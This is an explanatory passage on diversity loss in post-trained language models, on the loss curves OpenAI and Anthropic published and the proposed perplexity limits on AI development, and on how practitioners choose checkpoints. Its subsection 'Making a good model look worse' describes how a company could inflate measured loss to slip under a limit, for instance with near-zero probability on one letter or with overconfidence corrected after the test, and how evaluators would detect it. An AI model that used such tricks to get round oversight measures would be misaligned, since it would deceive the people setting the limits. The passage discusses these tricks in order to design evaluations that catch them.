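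γ = 1 + α/β.

For equally good answers, the effect is the same as dividing the temperature by γ. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, γ is 3, and two equally good answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% end at 77% and 23%.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model assigned the higher probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and neither estimate is plausibly due to chance.

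This is good evidence that raters favour typical text. But typical wording may be clearer even when two answers are equally correct, in which case some of the preference is reasonable. The estimates of α use probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimates don't show how much collapse the bias causes.

Results from the Tulu 3 family suggest that the bias is only part of the cause. When Zhang and colleagues asked its 70-billion-parameter models to continue poems, semantic diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the decline therefore happened before the developers trained the model directly on preferences.

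### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. The researchers argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to either request, but that the most typical response to the request for five is a varied set. With Verbalized Sampling, the Tulu model's diversity was still about 30% after DPO.

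People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

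*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o generated up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the correct ones. Asking for probabilities as well reduced coverage to 87.2%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4%, 93.8% and 89.3% respectively. The most reliable part of Verbalized Sampling therefore seems to be asking for many answers in one reply, which lets the model avoid repeating earlier answers.

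### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through three kinds of post-training. The Think version trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, drawn from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions started from the base model and went through only reinforcement learning.

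The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics and stories. They left out the Think model's reasoning and compared only final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity remained, on average, after each stage.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
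| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in SFT and hardly any after that. Instruct also lost a lot in DPO, which probably had less effect on Think because Think had less variety left to lose. SFT also increased variety in one case, taking the Instruct model from Think's 38% to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of data sources. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in their tasks and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more sources.

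The RL-Zero result looks surprising because Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. This corresponds to β = 0 in the formula, where the optimum puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. But automatic checks often give every correct answer the same reward, so many different answers can share the highest reward. Training also stopped far from the optimum. The RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K word problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

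Turning off the Think model's written reasoning didn't restore the variety of its answers, and it lowered their accuracy by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on the harder geometry problems. The narrowing therefore comes from what the model learned in training rather than from reasoning before it answers.

### Removing wrong answers or narrowing the right ones

Some of the variety in a base model's answers consists of mistakes, so post-training can reduce diversity just by removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring semantic diversity both across all the answers and across only the correct ones. Suppose post-training reduces diversity from 0.40 to 0.10 across all answers, and from 0.30 to 0.10 across correct answers. Diversity falls by 0.30 overall and by 0.20 among correct answers, so two thirds of the overall drop is real narrowing.

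The share varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of the drop that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three mathematics benchmarks | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

Nearly all of the apparent collapse on HumanEval was the removal of wrong programs, while most of it on IFEval was a loss of acceptable answers.

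Narrowing among correct answers also reduces the benefit of majority voting, in which a model answers several times and its most common answer is used. With 16 votes on GSM8K, the base model gained 24 percentage points and Think gained 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison used two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. An RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, gained 15 points from voting, while Think with its reasoning turned off gained 7.

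Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Similar answers from different models

If separate models collapse onto the same answers, using several of them won't restore much variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

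Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

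Metaphors about time illustrate the effect. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models formed two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores overstate the collapse. Any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and some vocabulary, so they should be more alike than answers to unrelated requests. Using Jiang's data, Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% of pairs above 0.8 with a sampling method intended to increase variety. This fairer comparison still shows some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated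 requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the description of the metaphors as two groups. They had an AI model label the comparisons in 2,150 metaphors from 43 models that Jiang's team had shared. A river appeared in 90.2% of the metaphors and weaving in 3.3%, and many other images appeared in small numbers. This breakdown describes the variety better, but the metaphors were even more concentrated than two equal groups would be.

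Neither paper has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and they might use that metaphor almost as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them. Language models often give similar answers to the same request, but these studies don't establish how much more alike those answers are than different people's answers.

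Rewording the request did help. The researchers tried five alternative wordings on 15 newer models. One asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. With the most effective wordings, the share of metaphors built on the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%, counting only metaphors that the AI labeller could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but that change could easily have been due to chance.

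### Rare words in a million poems

A small sample can't show whether a model has lost its less common answers or just seldom gives them. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Different models had written the requests, so the repetition in the poems can't come from a single phrasing of the request.

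Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits were specific to particular families, so the models haven't all collapsed in the same way. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

Even the model with the fewest rhymes produced poems with 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words within two lines of each other. But the most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all the rhymes, depending on the model. "Lazy" in the title means that the models can produce many different rhymes but rarely do.

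In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for only 12% of rhymes. Part of the difference between the human and model poems comes from sample size, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers a larger share of rhymes. Published poets are also a demanding standard. The comparison suggests that the models are more repetitive, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

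Different prompts can restore some variety partly because the model can still produce many rare rhymes, though a user who asks for only a few poems will seldom see them.

### Fine-tuning that restores variety

Skobelev and colleagues compared models' answers with those of thousands of people who had taken multiple-choice surveys. They gave each model a question and a demographic group, such as an age range and region, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. The typical collision ratio was close to 1 for one of the four models and between 1.6 and 2.9 for the other three, whose answers therefore varied much less than those of real people in the same group.

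They then fine-tuned the models on real survey responses. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. For the model that had started near 1, it rose as high as 2.2 before it recovered.

A shortage of data can cause collapse. Suppose a population is split evenly between two answers, and a model copies the frequencies in a random sample of two people. Half the time, both people give the same answer, and the model learns to give only that answer. Otherwise, the model learns the correct 50–50 split. Averaged over many models, neither answer is favoured, but the expected collision probability is 0.75 instead of 0.50. With a sample of 100 people, it would be 0.505.

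Skobelev and colleagues generalise this. For models trained on different random samples, the expected collision ratio is

1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 × Σ p(y)b(y)) / C(p),

where p is the true distribution, C(p) is its collision probability and b is the average error in the model's probability for each answer. The variance and squared bias can only increase the ratio. The last term can be negative, for instance when a model starts with nearly even probabilities and hasn't yet learned which answers are common. SFT can therefore produce too much variety as well as too little. But if the model's average probabilities are correct, limited data can only push it towards collapse.

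They also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most

√KL(p ‖ q),

where q is the model's distribution. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that gets close enough to the lowest possible cross-entropy on human answers must therefore have about the right amount of variety. Once the divergence reaches 1 nat, the bound says nothing, and the divergence of a long answer can easily exceed that.

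The researchers ran a similar experiment on whole programs and measured how alike the programs were in structure. Before fine-tuning, two Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers, and two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety.

These results fit with those from Olmo 3. SFT reproduces the variety in its data, so training on the outputs of two AI teachers can narrow a model's outputs, and training on the answers of thousands of survey respondents can broaden them. The survey results come from checkpoints chosen by early stopping, so they don't show what would happen if a developer kept training until the model overfitted. And a collision ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the model's answers are distributed like people's. If 80% of people say yes and 20% say no, a model that says yes 20%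 of the time and no 80% of the time has the same collision probability.

### When narrowing is wanted

Many questions should get the same answer every time. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability of being true, a useful assistant says "probably" in every reply, rather than "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest, even if people's answers would split that way. Narrowing the range of outputs is also mostly beneficial when it removes broken programs, as on HumanEval.

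In creative writing, individual readers and the wider public can have different interests. On a story-writing task, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 for the base Olmo 3 model to about 2.6 for Olmo 3 Think and Instruct, but an AI judge preferred Think and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who wants one story is therefore better off with Think or Instruct, though a magazine that receives hundreds of stories from them may not be.

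Narrowing is most worrying on questions where people legitimately disagree. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which opinions disappeared. A model would score as collapsed whether it always gave the same fair summary of several views or always argued for one of them.

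## Loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic

The loss figures that AI companies publish describe base models, so they don't reflect the effects of post-training, which can make a model much better at its tasks and its answers much less varied. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a measure that all AI developers could share. Anthropic replied in December with its own curve and several objections.

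### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when log-perplexity fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. The table converts these losses to perplexities and to the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

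| | Log-perplexity (nats) | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Models producing new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next range | 0.70–0.68 | 2.01–1.97 | 50–51% |

The differences look small partly because most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Suppose 80 of every 100 tokens are brackets, keywords and repeated names that every model predicts almost perfectly. The other 20 then account for all the loss. When the average loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the loss on those 20 tokens falls from 4.55 to 3.80, and the typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 1% to about 2%.

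These figures are held-out losses, though many people call them "pretraining loss", which is easy to confuse with training loss. OpenAI tested every model since GPT-3.5 on internal code that it had kept out of training. The figure listed for a reasoning model such as o1 is the loss of the base model it was built from.

### The argument from compression

Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a better compressor, or equivalently a better predictor, on a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only make use of that intelligence.

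Prediction takes ability because surface patterns are not always enough. A model can predict a closing bracket from the shape of the code around it, but predicting the number that a test expects a function to return requires working out what the function does. As a model gets better at predicting the easy tokens, a larger share of its remaining loss comes from tokens like that number. Some also comes from tokens that take little intelligence to predict, such as a programmer's favourite variable names, and learning these habits lowers the loss too.

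Loss has practical advantages over other measures of progress. Compute is easy to count, but it doesn't reflect improvements in efficiency, which let a developer train a better model with the same amount of compute. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, who was speaking personally and prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers also have to replace most benchmarks once the best models can answer nearly every question, whereas OpenAI has used held-out code to measure loss since GPT-3.5. Raschka finds it fascinating that the figures still correlate so well with how good the models seem in use.

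In the controlled experiments, models with a lower loss also usually scored better, at least when they were trained on the same data. OpenAI's training data must have changed a lot since 2022, so those experiments support its curve less directly.

A developer can use the curve to forecast the next model's loss, but needs other evidence to predict its abilities. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between losses of 0.70 and 0.68. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

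Nobody knows how much further the loss can fall, either, because part of it is the entropy of the code, which training cannot remove. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed a third of the avoidable loss if the entropy is 0.30 nats, but two thirds if it is 0.65. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki's own list of difficulties includes this unknown floor. Because of it, equal falls in loss need not mean equal gains in ability.

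### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the curve for METR. They left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before that point and 0.156 nats a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range.

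METR's estimates of the ratio range from about four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. The estimates vary partly because the earlier trend line combines two different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. A baseline that began with GPT-4 would be flatter and make the acceleration look even larger.

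The acceleration may be partly catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that this should be the default explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and drew on computing power it had previously been unable to use.

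GPT-4.5 fits this account. It was unusually large, and its loss was already about 0.876 in early 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 later had about the same loss. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's newer models to the level that the older, larger GPT-4.5 had already reached.

Alternatively, research itself may have become faster, for instance because AI now does more of it. The next few models should help distinguish the two explanations. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the loss took about three and a half years to fall from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of roughly 0.04 nats a year. If OpenAI has mostly been catching up, progress should slow towards that rate once it has used up the backlog. If research has become permanently faster, the loss should keep falling steeply until it nears the floor.

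The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact of the test. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord raised this concern, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the result. A small sample is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring their absolute loss, because all the models are tested on the same difficult tokens, so much of the random variation cancels. But if the sample contains a lot of one kind of code, a model trained on more of that kind will seem to have improved more than it has.

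### Why capability indices don't show the same break

In a METR research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich report that two other measures of ability did not speed up in early 2026: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and METR's own index. Both should also have sped up if loss captured everything that matters about ability.

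Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. When the loss later began to fall faster, the index did not speed up.

According to Techkoll, the METR researchers' proposed explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long answer, for example to work through a problem step by step. A model that gets better at this can score higher even if its base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so their scores reflect both lower loss in the base model and better use of long answers.

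For example, an index might rise by 16 points a year. In one year, better use of long answers might contribute 14 of those points and lower loss 2. In the next, they might contribute 6 and 10, respectively. The index would follow a straight line even though the main reason for its rise had changed.

This is only a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its research reports. Limiting every model's answers to the same short length would be one way to test it. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should show more of the 2026 acceleration and less of the earlier one.

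The timing at different companies gives this explanation some support. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, separates the index by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration only in late 2025, when their rate roughly doubled. Many people attribute the later acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it could instead be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, the clearest breaks in the index came from a stage of training that a base model's loss does not measure.

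### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but gives three reasons not to base a limit on it alone, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. First, loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Second, developers can change the loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Third, a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

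METR added Anthropic's curve to its analysis. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. It may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account, since a company with no backlog would have less catching up to do.

To illustrate the first drawback, Kaplan compares losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. These are the figures for OpenAI's models, as oaoage gives them:

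| Model | Loss of the base model (nats) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

The Rupture Brief reports the same loss for GPT-4o and o1, but their scores on the index differ by 15.5 points. OpenAI may well have built both from the same base model or from very similar ones, which would explain the equal losses. The comparison still shows how much a developer can add to a model after pretraining.

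GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, because o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 is not. Compared with GPT-4o, which is also not a reasoning model, GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 nats lower and scores 10 points higher. This agreement between loss and score is expected if loss mainly measures the starting point for post-training.

Even those 10 points may not all come from the lower loss, because OpenAI's post-training probably improved in the months between the two models. Anthropic's models show how large such improvements can be. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had about the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

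### Open models with the same perplexity

Comparisons between two models show that post-training matters, but not how quickly it improves. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text published after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted it for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit the formula

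ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date.

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in the score among models with equal perplexity. The estimate is 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so scores at fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast.

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.90), but it used both perplexity and release date, so this figure doesn't measure how well perplexity alone predicts ability. The wide range of model sizes also raises the R², because almost any measure of quality will separate a model with 8 billion parameters from one with a trillion. The remaining errors are still sizeable. If the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error would be about 3 points, or nearly half a year of progress at fixed perplexity.

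A correlation across models can't show what would happen if a developer lowered the loss and changed nothing else. Companies that train better base models may also be better at post-training, in which case some of the benefit attributed to lower perplexity would come from post-training. The date coefficient covers everything that changed over those 18 months, including longer answers and training aimed more closely at the benchmarks. Several models may come from the same company and share its methods, so the 19 results are not fully independent. When Ivanov looked at models from only one company, the estimate sometimes changed considerably, although 52% stayed within the margin of error.

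The result may not apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. All 19 models in the estimate are reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. OpenAI released both GPT-4o and o1 in 2024, but the 15.5 points between them would take more than two years at Ivanov's rate, if the two indices have similar scales.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on base-model perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result transfers. With a limit in place, companies would put more money and people into post-training, which could then improve faster than 6.9 points a year. But gains from post-training might also shrink if base models stopped improving, and a limit could then slow progress by more than half. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning. The estimate of 52%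 is therefore not a firm bound in either direction.

### Tokenizers and test data

Comparisons between companies need an adjustment for their tokenizers, such as the conversion to bits per byte. One company's curve needs the same adjustment if the tokenizer changes between models. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.96 nats per token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 0.05, although the uncorrected figures differ by only about 0.01.

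OpenAI made this change in 2024, so it can't explain a fall in 2026. But it could have made the trend in earlier years look flatter than it was, and the later acceleration look larger by comparison.

Each company tests its models on its own private code, so their losses differ for reasons that adjusting for tokenizers can't correct. Kaplan considers only the slopes of the companies' loss curves comparable, not their absolute losses. But the slopes also depend partly on the text. If half of one company's test code is boilerplate that every model predicts perfectly, and the other company's contains none, the same improvement on difficult tokens will produce a slope half as steep at the first company. An outside evaluator could avoid this by testing all the models on the same secret text.

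Ord also objected that OpenAI's test contains only code, and developers now train models on more code than they used to. Loss on code could fall for that reason alone. When Lourie and colleagues compared two training corpora, loss on code ranked models quite differently from loss on web text.

Ivanov checked this by calculating perplexity on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The three perplexities correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture hardly affected the result. This is good evidence that code can be a reasonable test for comparing a varied group of models. It's weaker evidence about OpenAI's curve, because the correlation could hold across open models even if one company had sharply increased the share of code in its training data in early 2026. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

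### Making a good model look worse

A developer who uses loss only for research has no reason to distort it. Under Pachocki's proposal, however, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had better ways to monitor AI behaviour. A company close to a limit would benefit from making its model's loss look higher than it is.

A capable model can have a high cross-entropy loss, because a few very bad predictions can outweigh many good ones. Both Ivanov and Larsen et al. describe a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could be extremely capable. The flaw would be harder to notice if the model gave Z a tiny probability instead of zero. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model's loss on each of those is 50 nats, its average loss rises by about 0.05, a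 third of the difference between 0.91 and 0.76.

An evaluator who could see the loss on each token would catch this version quickly, because the median loss would barely change and the entire increase would be on tokens that contain one letter. A company could also raise the loss by making the model slightly overconfident everywhere, then correct this after the test by raising the temperature. An evaluator could check for that by trying several temperatures and recording the lowest loss.

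Larsen and colleagues think perplexity is easier to game than they would like, but harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is a concrete number. They think a perplexity limit would be good, though other ways of slowing development would be better, and would accept it as part of a wider set of rules. Kaplan also favours several measures. Anthropic plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

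## How practitioners choose checkpoints and decide when to stop

A training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, but the developer usually keeps only one. Validation loss, benchmark scores and human ratings may each be best at a different checkpoint, and the differences between neighbouring checkpoints are often smaller than the measurement error.

### Building a held-out set

Developers normally split their data into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings and checkpoints, and evaluate the final choice on the test set. If they keep adjusting the model in response to test results, they are using the test set as a second validation set, and its scores will overstate how well the model performs on new data.

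Practitioners have to remove duplicates before they split the data into training and validation sets, or copies of the same text will end up in both. If 5% of the validation documents also appear in the training set, and the model has memorised them with almost zero loss, a model with a loss of 3.00 on new text will have a validation loss of about 2.85.

Near-copies cause the same problem. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on mathematics data that contained several rewordings of the same questions, so they kept all versions of a question on one side of the split. One of their validation sets had 305 examples but 244 different source questions, so it also held less information than 305 different questions would. With code, a developer can keep each repository on one side of the split.

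Public benchmarks leak into training data because their questions and answers circulate online. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested models on the 1,264 competition mathematics problems left after removing every problem whose text matched a problem in any of six public training sets. Text matching misses translations and paraphrases, so Duan also used 268 problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, which were newer than the training data of one of the two groups of models.

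Sebastian Raschka recommends drawing the validation set from the intended use. A model with several uses needs a separate validation loss for each. Suppose 90% of the validation tokens come from web pages and 10% from code. If the loss falls by 0.02 nats on web pages and rises by 0.15 nats on code, the average falls by 0.003 nats, and a developer who looks only at the average will miss the rise on code.

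### Early stopping

Early stopping needs a held-out measure and a patience setting, which is the number of evaluations in a row without improvement that the developer will accept. With validation loss, the procedure is:

1. After each epoch, compute the validation loss.
2. If it is the lowest so far, save the checkpoint and set a counter to zero.
3. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches the patience setting, stop training and return to the saved checkpoint.

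Here is an invented run in which a judge also grades answers to 200 held-out prompts:

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Answers judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.52 | 82 (41%) |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 100 (50%) |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 112 (56%) |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 120 (60%) |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.47 | 114 (57%) |

With a patience of 1, training stops after epoch 4, when the validation loss first rises, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from epoch 3. With a patience of 2, training continues to epoch 5, but the developer still keeps the same checkpoint. A higher patience makes training less likely to stop because of a chance rise, but it uses more compute.

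The same procedure works with answer quality, except that higher is better. A patience of 1 then stops training after epoch 5 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 4. The InstructGPT paper used a reward score in this way to choose a checkpoint from well after validation loss reached its lowest point. If a run takes little compute, the simplest approach is to save every checkpoint and choose one after the run finishes.

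Epoch 4 produced only eight more good answers than epoch 3. Suppose 20 answers changed from bad to good between the two epochs and 12 changed from good to bad. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the difference would have a standard error of √32, or about 5.7 answers, so a lead of eight could easily be due to chance. The developer needs to test more prompts to be confident that epoch 4 is better.

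The learning rate schedule also affects the choice of checkpoint. If the rate falls to zero over five epochs, the epoch 3 checkpoint comes before the final low-rate updates, which usually reduce the loss. A new run whose rate falls to zero over three epochs may therefore produce a better model than that checkpoint.

### Measures other than loss

Developers use several other measures, each with its own blind spots:

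| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task benchmark | Accuracy on a fixed set of questions | Other skills, and whether the model has seen the answers |
| Ratings by people or a model | Overall quality of single answers | Errors the rater can't spot, and repetition across answers |
| pass@k | Whether repeated attempts find a correct answer | How often one attempt succeeds |
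| Diversity | How much the answers differ | Whether the answers are any good |

Pass@k requires a reliable way to check answers. It is useless for multiple-choice questions when k is large, because a model that guesses at random among four options will almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 64 attempts.

Estimating pass@k also takes some care. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, uses the standard formula for n sampled answers, of which c are correct:

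pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler calculation 1 − 0.8³ gives 49%, and on average it is too low.

When a checkpoint has a low loss but generates bad text, the cause may be a bug. Raschka suggests checking that the target at each position is the next token and not the current one, that the model can't access future tokens, and that the loss ignores padding, the filler that makes sequences equally long. If the loss is computed correctly, the next thing to check is the generation code, which may be loading the wrong checkpoint or tokenizer, or leaving out the prompt format used in fine-tuning.

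### Which benchmarks separate models reliably

A benchmark helps developers choose between models only if the differences between the models' scores are larger than the random fluctuations in those scores. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 30 benchmarks. The signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the group's mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of the scores of one run's last few checkpoints, divided by their mean. If the group's scores range from 40% to 50%, and the last checkpoints' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around a similar mean, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20.

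The noise in benchmark scores can be large enough to affect decisions. Among the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters, scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points.

Heineman and colleagues then tested whether a high signal-to-noise ratio helps developers make better decisions. They used small and large models trained on 25 corpora and measured decision accuracy, which is how often the small models put a pair of corpora in the same order as the large ones. The ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks, while signal and noise separately predicted it poorly.

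Removing questions can make a benchmark better. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 percentage points higher than the full test. Some of the noisy subjects have faulty answer keys. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

The most effective change was to measure the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, instead of accuracy. This table shows the effect when models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking of models with 1 billion:

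| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, accuracy → loss | Decision accuracy, accuracy → loss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% |
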